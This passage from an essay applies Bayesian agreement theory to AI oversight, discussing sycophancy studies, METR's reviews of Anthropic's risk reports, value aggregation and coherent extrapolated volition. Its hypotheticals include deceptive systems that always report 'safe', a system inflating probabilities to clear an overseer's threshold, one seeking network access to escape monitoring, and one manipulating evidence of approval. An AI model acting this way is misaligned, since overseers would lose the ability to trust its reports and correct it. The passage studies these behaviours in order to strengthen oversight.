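The assumption that deception is unrelated to the quality of the plan is generous, because a system that means harm has a reason to propose harmful plans. Suppose only 35% of deceptive systems' plans are safe, compared with 85% of honest systems' plans, which keeps the overall probability of a safe plan at 0.7. Hearing "safe" then raises the overseer's probability only to 0.77. In the extreme case, where deceptive systems propose only unsafe plans and honest systems only safe ones, hearing "safe" slightly lowers the probability, to 0.69, because honest systems sometimes fail to recognise a safe plan while deceptive systems always say "safe".

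Repeated reassurance can also become suspicious. If deception and safety are independent again, an honest system should say "safe" about 68% of such plans. After ten plans in a row that the system calls safe, the overseer should be about 95% sure that it is deceptive, and the tenth "safe" should move the overseer only from 0.70 to 0.71. (A deceptive system that was honest about routine plans would avoid this.)

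### Trust in ordinary life

*Aumann-agreement is common*, a blog post, argues that people reach agreement in the way Aumann described all the time, because they trust each other. Its main example comes from a holiday in Norway, when the writer knew nothing about the ferry to Oslo, read the sailing times on a website and believed them. On the post's broad definition, the writer and the ferry company had disagreed until then, since they gave different probabilities to a sailing at a given hour. Such disagreements end at once, so we forget them and remember the ones in which people suspect each other of bias, as in politics. This makes disagreement seem hard to resolve.

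Several readers objected that this isn't Aumann's theorem, because in most of the examples information flows one way, nobody has common knowledge of anything, and nobody knows anyone else's prior. One reader added that people who trust each other may converge on arbitrary beliefs, as children do when they adopt their parents' religion. The readers are right about the theorem. A traveller who reads a timetable only needs to judge how likely the company would be to publish those times if they were wrong, and the overseer in the calculation above only needed the same kind of judgement. But the post's explanation of why some disagreements last is plausible and does not depend on the theorem.

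The one failure of the holiday shows that a source must be informative as well as honest to deserve trust. A storm had damaged the railway to Bergen, but the train company's website kept offering tickets until the last moment. The company wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but its website was as uninformative about whether the train would run as a system that always outputs "safe" is about safety. The writer found out from someone who heard about the travel plans and kept insisting that the train would not run.

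### Systems that adopt the overseer's view

A system can also fail by agreeing with whatever the overseer thinks, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*. The overseer then learns nothing from their agreement.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) models this in a way that fits the calculation above. At a rate λ, the system gives a sycophantic answer, repeating the user's stated view whatever its own evidence suggests. Otherwise it honestly reports what that evidence suggests. If the overseer announces that the plan looks safe and then asks the system, a λ of 0.3 has the same effect as a 30% chance of deception, and the reply "safe" raises the overseer's probability of safety from 0.7 to 0.87. If λ is 1, the overseer should stay at 0.7. An answer that contradicts the overseer still deserves full weight, because a sycophantic answer would have agreed.

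Unlike deception, this bias comes from something the overseer said, so the overseer can avoid it by asking first and giving an opinion afterwards. In the agreement protocol for a doctor and a predictive model, the model gives its prediction first. An overseer who has already given an opinion can ask again in two new conversations, claiming in one that the plan looks safe and in the other that it looks dangerous. If the system agrees both times, neither answer is evidence about whether the plan is safe.

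*BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy with a similar comparison. The researchers ask a model for a probability without mentioning anyone's opinion, then with the opinion of an unnamed third party, and then with the user's own. They record how far the probability moves and, separately, whether it ends up further from the answer Bayes' rule requires. A shift towards the user's opinion can reduce the error. If the evidence supports 80% and a model says 60% when asked neutrally, a user's hint that pushes it to 75% makes it more accurate, though for a bad reason.

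Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested four recent models on multiple-choice questions. For questions that a model answered correctly, they added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer. Models often followed the claim when it came from the user, but did so more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's. It made little difference whether the models were told that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, so a wish to please the reader does not seem to explain the behaviour.

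Researchers have concluded that a sycophantic model gives too much weight to weak evidence, through the same process it uses to learn from good evidence. This makes it hard to remove sycophancy without also impairing that learning. In a further test, half the suggestions were wrong, and the other half corrected a mistake the model had made.

| | Adopts the user's suggestion | Adopts a credible source's suggestion |
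|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Each model followed the credible source only about 1.3 times as often as it followed the user, so the models differ mainly in how readily they change their answers, whatever the source. The first column alone makes Opus 5 look much better because it doesn't show this. Instructions that warned models only about deferring to users also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models likewise weakened their updating on reliable sources.

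An overseer should test a system with good evidence as well as with unsupported opinions, because a system that ignores the opinions may also ignore proof that a backup has failed.

### Deferring to a more capable system

If a system is honest and usually right, an overseer who interferes may make things worse. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people working alone were right 55% of the time, an AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. Copying the system's answers would have been four percentage points more accurate than working with it.

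This result is typical. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested the AI system alone, the pair did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found a gain of 0.64 and a shortfall of 0.23.

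The second comparison is demanding, because an overseer may not know in advance whether the person or the system will do better. Taking the higher of the two scores in an experiment also raises the benchmark slightly by chance. The results varied widely between experiments, and AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers. Still, two largely separate sets of studies found results in the same direction, so it would be rash for an overseer to assume that adding human judgment improves a decision.

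Pairs did better when the person and the system handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that dividing the task may not have caused the better results. We should expect this pattern if each has evidence the other lacks. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that such a pair may even settle on an answer that neither first proposed.

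These experiments measure accuracy, but an overseer is also there in case the system is deceptive. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 plans are unsafe. When the system is honest, it judges 95% of plans correctly, the overseer alone judges 80% correctly, and their errors are independent.

| Who decides | Honest system: unsafe plans approved | Honest system: safe plans blocked | Deceptive system: unsafe plans approved | Deceptive system: safe plans blocked |
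|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer alone | 60 | 140 | 60 | 140 |
| System alone (overseer defers) | 15 | 35 | 300 | 0 |
| Both must approve | 3 | 168 | 60 | 140 |

Deferring to an honest system reduces total mistakes from 200 to 50, but deferring to a deceptive one lets through every unsafe plan. If the chance of deception is 30%, an overseer who defers will approve about 100 unsafe plans on average, compared with about 20 if the overseer and the system must both approve. Requiring both approvals also means the hospital rejects many safe plans. This is worthwhile when an unsafe plan could kill a patient, but probably not when it would only delay an email.

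The second approval protects the hospital only if the overseer reaches it independently. An overseer who hears "safe" should raise their estimate from 0.7 to 0.87, but if they sign because of that increase, their signature only repeats the system's verdict. The overseer should write down a verdict before hearing the system's and keep it separate from the estimate they reach afterwards. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly recommends that research teams settle when they need independent judgments before anyone communicates. An overseer who defers for years may also lose the skill to judge plans alone, an effect that Vaccaro and colleagues' data do not cover.

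### Reasons that the overseer cannot understand

An overseer who doubts a system's conclusion would normally ask for its reasons. The economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) thinks asking may stop working. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, he distinguishes *asymmetric information*, where one party knows more facts, from *asymmetric understanding*, where one party thinks in concepts the other does not have. A bank that conceals a bad loan has more information than its regulator, but both know what a bad loan is. An AI agent might act on a pattern that no human concept describes. It can also learn how people think and respond, while people cannot reliably predict what it will do.

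Aumann's theorem assumes that each party knows what the other could have observed. If an AI system divides up the world in ways that the overseer cannot describe, the overseer cannot work out which possibilities the system's estimate rules out, and the theorem no longer guarantees that exchanging estimates will lead to agreement.

The overseer can still learn from such a system as one learns from an instrument. The calculation above used 95% for the honest system's accuracy, and an overseer could get that figure from records of past plans without understanding any of the system's reasons. The chance of deception is harder to estimate. Brunnermeier argues that people cannot verify an agent's objectives from outside if they cannot express them in their own categories, so misalignment becomes undetectable. If so, the overseer may have to keep using something like the 30% estimate, however accurate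 the system becomes.

Brunnermeier presents this as an extreme scenario to prepare for, expects the benefits of AI to outweigh the risks, and acknowledges that explainability is a matter of degree. The worry seems strongest for trading programs that learn by trial and error. A language model has learned from human writing and can at least offer reasons in human terms, although they may not be what produced its answer. Brunnermeier proposes precautions that include simpler rules for central banks and separate markets that keep a human fallback. The fallback has the same purpose as the overseer's independent verdict, since it still works if the trust is misplaced.

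### METR and Anthropic's risk report

Most people can't investigate an AI system's honesty themselves, so they have to rely on an institution. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the risks from the company's own models, argues that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably stop most harm from narrower misalignment. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude. Because Claude is the system being assessed, readers would have reason to heavily discount its praise, but not its criticism.

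For the testing organisation METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough, rather than because they thought Anthropic's training or safeguards had worked. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

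Two parties who agree on a model's risk for different reasons may disagree about the next model. Suppose a company puts the chance that its model is dangerously misaligned at 2%, and the chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe at 50%. A reviewer puts the same chances at 20% and 5%. Both arrive at a risk of 1%, although they disagree about both of the chances that produce it. If the next model is more capable and the reviewer raises the 5% to 50%, the reviewer's risk estimate becomes 10% while the company's is still 1%.

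METR (2026) had reached a similar position in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that a staff survey supporting the argument was too small and too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic's stated confidence seems to have had little influence, as should be the case in an independent check.

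The public is in a weaker position. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have METR's opinion without most of the evidence behind it, much like the agents in Aumann's theorem, but they cannot reply and have to decide how far to trust METR.

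Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR should not be trusted far. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Anthropic could also veto publication of the October review, although Anthropic made no redactions and METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions. A veto makes a favourable review less informative only if the reviewers softened it to get it published. But because Anthropic could have blocked the review, readers should have wondered why if none had appeared.

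Someone who shares Gyges's suspicions can still learn a good deal from METR. Friendly reviewers might well call a risk low even if it was not, so their agreement with Anthropic should count for less, as should the word "safe" from a system that may be deceptive. But friendliness would not lead them to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate or its monitoring weak, so those findings deserve close to full weight.

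## Agreement about facts and agreement about values

METR and Anthropic could agree on the exact probability that a model will cause a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to release it. Whether a risk is low enough to accept depends partly on how bad the outcome would be, and Aumann's theorem concerns only probabilities.

Suppose an AI system and its overseer have exchanged estimates until both give a plan a 0.9 probability of success. Both value success at 1 and stopping at 0. The overseer counts failure as −20, because a patient might die, and the system counts it as −2. The expected value of going ahead is

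- for the overseer, 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1;
- for the system, 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7.

The overseer would stop and the system would proceed, although they agree about how likely the plan is to work.

More generally, let p be the probability of success and L the loss from failure, in units of the gain from success. Going ahead is worth p − (1 − p)L, which is positive when

p > L/(1 + L).

The overseer's threshold is therefore 20/21, or about 0.95, and the system's is 2/3, or about 0.67. They make opposite decisions only when the agreed probability lies between these two numbers. If a successful test of the backup raised the probability to 0.97, both would go ahead. That would end their disagreement about this plan without changing either's values, but they would disagree again about the next plan that both rated at 0.9.

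A difference in values can also prevent agreement about facts, because it gives the system a reason to misreport. If the system knows that the overseer's threshold is 0.95, it can get the outcome it prefers by reporting 0.96 when it believes 0.9. An overseer who knows about this incentive should discount the report, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

### Why choices do not reveal beliefs

The overseer may be unable to tell from the system's choices whether they disagree about facts or values. A party goes ahead whenever its estimate of the odds of success, p/(1 − p), exceeds L. A reckless system with accurate odds and an L of 2 goes ahead when the odds are better than 2 to 1. So does an overconfident system that has the overseer's L of 20 but overestimates all odds tenfold. Faced with the same decisions, the two systems would make the same choices, even over years of observation.

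Savage proved that if a person's choices satisfy certain axioms, we can represent that person as maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. We can try to find those probabilities by offering the person bets. Someone who would rather win $100 if the plan succeeds than if it fails presumably thinks success is more likely, but this assumes that the $100 is worth the same to them in both cases. If it isn't, their utility is *state-dependent*.

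*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) develops an example from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published in 1987). Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, but money would be worth half as much to him if she died. He will then bet exactly like someone who gives her a 2/3 chance of survival and values money equally either way. His bets are consistent, so no number of them would reveal the difference. As Mongin notes in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, even choices that satisfy the usual axioms fit infinitely many combinations of probabilities and state-dependent utilities.

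Some forms of state-dependence are easier to detect. In one of Baccelli's variations, Mr Smith would become more cautious as a widower and value money at the square root of its amount. He thinks his wife has a 50% chance of dying, and that another event, which can happen only if she lives, has a 10% chance. With $100 at stake, he would rather bet on the other event, but with $9 at stake, he would rather bet on her death. An observer can tell from this reversal that his bets do not simply follow his beliefs.

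An AI system's bets could be misleading in the same way. Suppose a developer rewards the system's predictions with points that the system values only while it is running. The system would then never bet on being shut down, however likely it thought that was.

Baccelli argues that we cannot solve this problem using choices alone. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind proposed in 1983, according to Mongin, that we also use hypothetical preferences, meaning what people would choose if they held some stipulated probabilities. An overseer could ask the system whether it would go ahead if the plan had a 95% chance of success, then 90%, and so on. If it switched to stopping at 67%, its L would be 2, and the overseer could ask separately for its actual estimate. Mongin worries that people may not be able to make sense of choosing by probabilities they do not hold. A system that wanted the overseer's trust could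 also report the overseer's threshold as its own.

### When a system chooses badly

We have so far assumed that the system acts sensibly on its beliefs and values. Without that assumption, its behaviour reveals even less. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider how an AI system might learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies equally to overseers trying to learn what an AI system wants by watching it.

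One way to model an agent is with a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer knows the agent's behaviour, π, and looks for pairs (p, R) that would produce it, so that p(R) = π.

Every possible reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. More observation would not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

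It is tempting to dismiss that planner as contrived and look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that some of the simplest pairs are absurd:

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It behaves this way regardless |
| To do exactly what it does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing exactly what it does | As badly as possible |

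A realistic account of a person's values and biases is probably more complicated than any of these, although the argument for this claim is informal. Any realistic account also has an equally simple opposite, in which both the values and the planning are reversed. If a system has run a hospital's computers well for years, its behaviour alone cannot rule out that its goal is to cause outages and that it plans so badly that it prevents them.

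Nobody would believe that, and people often agree about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share some assumptions about values and rationality that we did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. One might be that agents seldom work hard to bring about what they dread. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be the case from what is the case without some further assumption.

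Suppose the system switches off a server that turns out to be in use. It may have misjudged the odds, given too little weight to outages or planned badly. It may also have been unlucky, since one in ten plans with a 0.9 chance of success will fail on average. If, according to its records, 90% of the plans it rated at 0.9 succeeded, its estimates are probably not the cause. Evidence about its training or internal workings may also help identify the cause, because the theorem covers only behaviour.

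Better data would correct an overconfident system but would make a reckless one more effective at saving money by putting patients at risk. Until the overseer knows which kind of system it has, it is safer for the system to supply probabilities and for the overseer to check them against outcomes and apply the 0.95 threshold.

### Deciding as a group

People sometimes have to make a joint decision even though their values differ. Suppose Alice and Bob direct two hospitals that share an AI system. They agree on the probabilities, but Alice's loss from failure is 20 and Bob's is 2.

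Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if Alice, Bob and the group all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever both of them are, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, the group's loss from failure is 11, so it would require about a 0.92 chance of success and reject a plan with a 0.9 chance. The theorem does not determine the weights, and the group would accept the plan if Bob's utilities counted for more than about 61% of the total.

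When beliefs differ too, combining the members' probabilities in one calculation and their utilities in another does not work in general. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that if such a procedure respects unanimous beliefs and never chooses an option when every member expects to do better with another, it must always take the group's beliefs from a single member. *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) obtains similar results in Savage's framework. Under a weak requirement to respect unanimous preferences, one member is a dictator, and under a stronger version no solution exists. There can be exceptions when the members' beliefs or values are related in special ways.

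*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) shows the source of the conflict with an example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so by the earlier formula each wants to fight if his chance of winning is above 5/6. Each puts his own chance at 85%, so both want the duel. But if the group weights their utilities equally, either result is worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2, so the duel is worse than calling it off, whoever wins. The group could justify the duel only by giving one man's utilities more than 5/6 of the weight and largely accepting his belief that he will win.

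Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that agreement on a choice should carry no weight when the reasons behind it conflict. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some hope it will end the country's old way of life, while others value that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it intact. Likewise, an overseer and an AI system could both favour giving the system wider network access, the overseer because they expect this to make monitoring easier and the system because it expects to escape monitoring.

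Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to follow its members' shared preference only when they agree on the probabilities of the outcomes, which the duelists do not. They prove that the group's utilities must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with no need for a dictator.

But even a shared probability can be a poor guide. In another of Mongin's examples, with numbers added here, Alice and Bob each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black, look at it privately, and put it back. An observer asks each of them for the probability that they drew an even number of white balls between them, counting zero as even. Both drew white, so both say 10%, the chance that the other did too. Anyone who had drawn black would have said 90%. The observer can therefore work out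 that both balls were white and the number is certainly even, whereas averaging the two answers would give 10%.

Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object to the condition that Gilboa and colleagues propose on the related ground that people may agree on a probability only because each lacks the other's evidence. They treat what the group should believe as a question about evidence and how to weigh its members' interests as an ethical question, and see no reason why one theorem should answer both. Alice and Bob should therefore pool what they know before arguing about how bad a failure would be.

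Averaging beliefs also gives different results depending on whether people average before or after updating on new evidence. If two people put the chance that a server is needed at 60% and 10%, the average is 35%. Updating that average on the quiet log described earlier gives 12%, but averaging their separately updated estimates gives 15%. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group that updates by Bayes' rule must combine beliefs geometrically, while still adding up values. With equal weights, this means taking the square root of the product of the two people's odds, which gives 9% after the log whether they combine or update first.

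### Bargains that reward better predictions

Parties with different beliefs can also agree in advance that their machine's priorities will depend on what it observes. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks which such agreements are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, each judging by their own beliefs. A Pareto optimal policy must maximise a weighted sum of the two expected utilities, with each party's expectation calculated from that party's own probabilities. Since each expectation is an average over what the machine might observe, after an observation o the machine should maximise

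w₁ P₁(o) E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ P₂(o) E₂[U₂ | o].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the initial weights. Each observation multiplies a party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to that observation, so the machine increasingly serves whoever predicts better. If the parties have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 27, more than the 20 they would get from sharing. No fixed pair of weights would produce this policy. After three such independent observations, all favouring Alice, her weight relative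 to Bob's would have grown by a factor of 729.

However, Alice and Bob cannot both be right to expect 27, because the robot always gives one of them 30 and the other nothing. Sharing would give them 40 between them. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, accept trades based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong, but note that a trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean somebody is mistaken. They count a trade as an improvement only if some shared belief could make it attractive to everyone. Alice and Bob's bargain fails this test, because it is attractive to her only if the probability of red is at least 2/3, and to him only if it is at most 1/3.

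An overseer should be especially wary of such a bargain with an AI system. If the system predicted better, its values would gradually come to outweigh the overseer's, although accurate predictions are no evidence of good values. An overseer who expects the system to predict better should adopt its predictions and keep the weight on each party's values fixed. Critch assumes that the parties have already learned what they can from each other's opinions, and acknowledges that they might misreport their beliefs or values to get a better deal.

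### What would the overseer approve?

A defender of agreement theorems could reply that we can turn a question about values into one about facts. Whether a 0.9 chance of success is good enough depends on one's values, but the overseer's approval of the plan is an event with a probability, so Aumann's theorem applies to it. Even a system with an L of 2 can predict that an overseer with an L of 20 will refuse. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and Nayebi's framework take this approach by treating people's values as something to estimate.

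If the system predicts whether the overseer will approve each plan, a hospital can check every prediction, including those about rejected plans. Nobody learns whether a rejected plan would have worked, but the overseer's decision is known. These decisions provide the outcomes required for a protocol based on calibration.

But, as with Nayebi's framework, a system that correctly predicts a refusal may still ignore it. The question also doesn't specify what counts as approval. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.9, but the overseer has misread a report and believes 0.97. The overseer will approve the plan but would refuse it if they had read the report correctly. A system that aims at actual approval has no reason to correct the mistake, and may have a reason to cause such mistakes. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, warns that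 a system uncertain about people's utilities may have an incentive to manipulate the evidence about those utilities, for example by drugging people so that they report being satisfied.

Aiming at informed approval avoids rewarding the system for the overseer's mistakes, but there may be no single answer to predict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's judgments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. If an overseer would approve a plan when asked first about its savings but refuse it when asked first about its risks, somebody has to decide which answer counts. The system might try to predict what the overseer would approve if the overseer made no errors, but it would have to know which of the overseer's reactions are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it cannot learn this from the overseer's past decisions alone.

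## Whether idealized humans would converge

If an overseer approves a plan because they misread a report, an AI system could follow the judgment they would have made after reading it correctly. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed something similar for all of humanity.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would not help him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose his *volition*, and working it out *extrapolation*. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he wishes he did not feel. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count it as part of Fred's volition.

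In Yudkowsky's proposal, an extremely powerful AI system would do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and "had grown up farther together". It would act only where this extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere". He meant the proposal as a starting point that extrapolated humanity could vote to replace.

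Coherence is a matter of degree and not a simple majority vote. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a specific outcome. Where the future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, it should leave their options open. (By the end of the same essay, Yudkowsky was less sure that the initial system should weigh wishes in this way, because it might make the starting rules too hard to change.)

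If people's wishes still conflict, the system must not force an answer. Yudkowsky would let it extrapolate further or carry out the steps in a different order. If that also failed, it should conclude that humanity does not want anything in this sense, and "fail visibly and safely". He also does not think coherence guarantees a good result. He considers it a real possibility that 80% of people would turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation and vote to exclude the other 20%. A "Last Judge" might therefore inspect the outcome, with the power to switch the system off but not to change its answer.

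### From shared facts to shared values

Yudkowsky does not appeal to Aumann, but agreement theorems seem to offer a short argument that idealized people would want the same things:

1. Idealized people are Bayesians.
2. They share a prior.
3. They have common knowledge of each other's opinions.
4. So they agree about the facts.
5. So they agree about values.

We can define idealized humans as Bayesians, although knowing more and thinking faster would not by themselves make them so. The common prior that agreement theorems require is harder to grant, because extra knowledge does not remove a difference in priors unless people also agree on what the evidence means. Growing up together might bring their priors closer. Common knowledge of each other's opinions is easier to grant for imagined people than for real ones, since we can imagine them talking honestly for as long as they need.

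The fourth step follows from the first three, but the more we idealize people, the less we need the theorem to reach it. If everyone knew every fact, they would agree about the facts whatever their priors had been. The theorem is needed only if idealized people still have different evidence.

The fifth step does not follow, just as it did not for the overseer and the AI system that both gave a plan a 0.9 chance of success. Suppose a hospital has one kidney, which would give a 25-year-old patient another 30 years of life or a 60-year-old patient another 10. Alice and Bob agree on every medical fact, but Alice would give the kidney to the younger patient because that saves more years, while Bob would draw lots because he thinks both patients have an equal claim. If the patients were Alice's daughter and Bob's mother, Alice and Bob might disagree simply because each wanted to save their own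 relative. Taylor and Bosworth (2020) make the same point about political disagreement.

### Moral claims as objects of probability

The best way to repair the argument is to treat "the hospital should give the kidney to the younger patient" as a claim that is true or false. Alice and Bob could then assign it a probability, and Aumann's theorem would apply to it as it does to any other claim.

Bosworth and Taylor (2020), in *The Impossibility of a Bayesian Liberal?*, use this idea against the philosopher John Rawls's view that reasonable people would continue to disagree about what makes a life good but could agree on fair terms for living together. They reply that ideal reasoners who could agree on fair terms should also be able to agree about the good life. They argue that the usual excuses for disagreement, such as ambiguous language and insincerity, apply at least as much to politics.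 The complexity of a moral outlook doesn't excuse disagreement either, because a utilitarian who talks to a religious fundamentalist only has to say what she believes, not explain all her reasons.

For the theorem to apply, the possible states must include moral facts. There must be two states that are identical except that saving more years matters most in one and not in the other. Many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been different, which would make one of these states impossible. If reasoning alone could show which one, ideal reasoners would already know and would not need to exchange opinions. If it could not, they would need evidence and a common prior over moral claims.

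Suppose Alice gives a 90% probability to the claim that saving more years matters most, and Bob gives it 20%. Learning more about kidneys will not move either of them if they think the medical facts would be the same whether the claim was true or false. Moral intuitions might be evidence, but Alice and Bob may disagree about how strong that evidence is. Suppose they learn that most thoughtful people share Alice's intuition. Alice considers this three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so she moves to about 96%. Bob thinks evolution would have given people this intuition either way, so he stays at 20%. They are now further apart, as they were after the safety test.

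Bosworth and Taylor answer with Hanson's argument about the origins of priors. If Alice would have had Bob's moral outlook had she grown up in his family, she should not favour her own just because it is hers. They suggest giving more weight to outlooks that developed where people could discuss and disagree freely. This suggestion is attractive, but it assumes that free discussion helps people find moral truth. Someone who thinks the highest good is obedience to a sacred text may see free discussion as a source of error, so the two sides would also need a common prior about whether it leads to moral truth.

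Bosworth and Taylor think that disagreement about the good can still be rational if words like "good" work somewhat like "I" and "here". If Alice says "I live in the United Kingdom", Bob can believe her without concluding that he lives there too. Similarly, if "good" refers partly to the speaker's own standards, Bob can accept that Alice has spoken truly when she calls something good without calling it good himself. Their opinions are then about different events, so the theorem does not apply.

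Their argument for this reading is that explanations of why something is good end in "it just is", much as Alice's knowledge that she is the person speaking ends in "I just know I am". This is weak evidence, because explanations in mathematics also end in axioms, and nobody thinks arithmetic depends on the speaker. But the reading is coherent, so anyone who wants to apply Aumann's theorem to morality needs a reason to reject it.

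Even complete agreement about moral claims might not produce agreement in action. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, distinguishes two views of moral belief. On the *externalist* view, Alice and Bob could both become certain that they ought to give more to charity, yet only Alice might want to. On the *internalist* view, anyone who believes this must feel some motivation to give, but Bob might want a new car more. He might even avoid arguments he expected to persuade him. Idealizing Bob by showing him all the arguments would prevent this, but he could object that he never wanted to be idealized that way.

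A single probability also leaves out how much a moral claim matters. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, reviews a paper by the philosopher Michael Smith that distinguishes a person's confidence in a moral judgment, the stability of that confidence, and the judgment's importance. Alice and Bob might both be 90% sure that breaking a promise is wrong, while Alice considers it serious and Bob considers it trivial. We could treat seriousness as another quantity to estimate, but they would need a common prior about that too.

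### What different theories of morality imply

*Moral realists* believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so they can accept assigning probabilities to moral claims. They still have to explain how people would find out which claims are true. Forethought discusses one possible explanation, that good experiences have a property people notice when they have them, which makes them more likely to believe the experience is good. If so, people with very different starting points could get similar evidence. Forethought thinks that realism makes people more likely to agree in their moral beliefs, but makes a lack of motivation to act on those beliefs a bigger problem, since the true morality might strike most people as alien.

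Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. Some of them, called non-cognitivists, think that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than a belief. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* extends this view by treating moral doubt as being torn between attitudes rather than as being unsure whether something is true. Bosworth and Taylor reply that people generally regard their moral views as true, and that the theorem does not require an opinion to be correct. But it does require opinions to vary with evidence about a shared set of states. If Bob's disapproval of lotteries is only an attitude, Alice learns something about Bob when she hears of it, but nothing about lotteries.

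*Subjectivists* think that what is right for Alice depends on what she would want, perhaps after idealization. Alice and Bob can then assign probabilities to separate claims about what an idealized Alice would want and what an idealized Bob would want. Aumann's theorem could apply to both claims, in which case Alice and Bob would agree on the probability of each. They might both be certain that an idealized Alice would favour the younger patient and that an idealized Bob would favour the lottery.

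*Constructivists* think that a suitable procedure determines which moral principles are correct. Rawls's version concerns which political principles reasonable citizens could accept, and he said that it "does without the concept of truth". Citizens can still have probabilities about what the procedure would produce, and the theorem could help them agree on a prediction, but it cannot determine which procedure they should use. Smith defends a related view that connects what is valuable with what people would be disposed to want under suitable conditions. On such views, convergence may be part of what makes a moral claim true, so nobody can simply assume it.

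### Different routes of reflection

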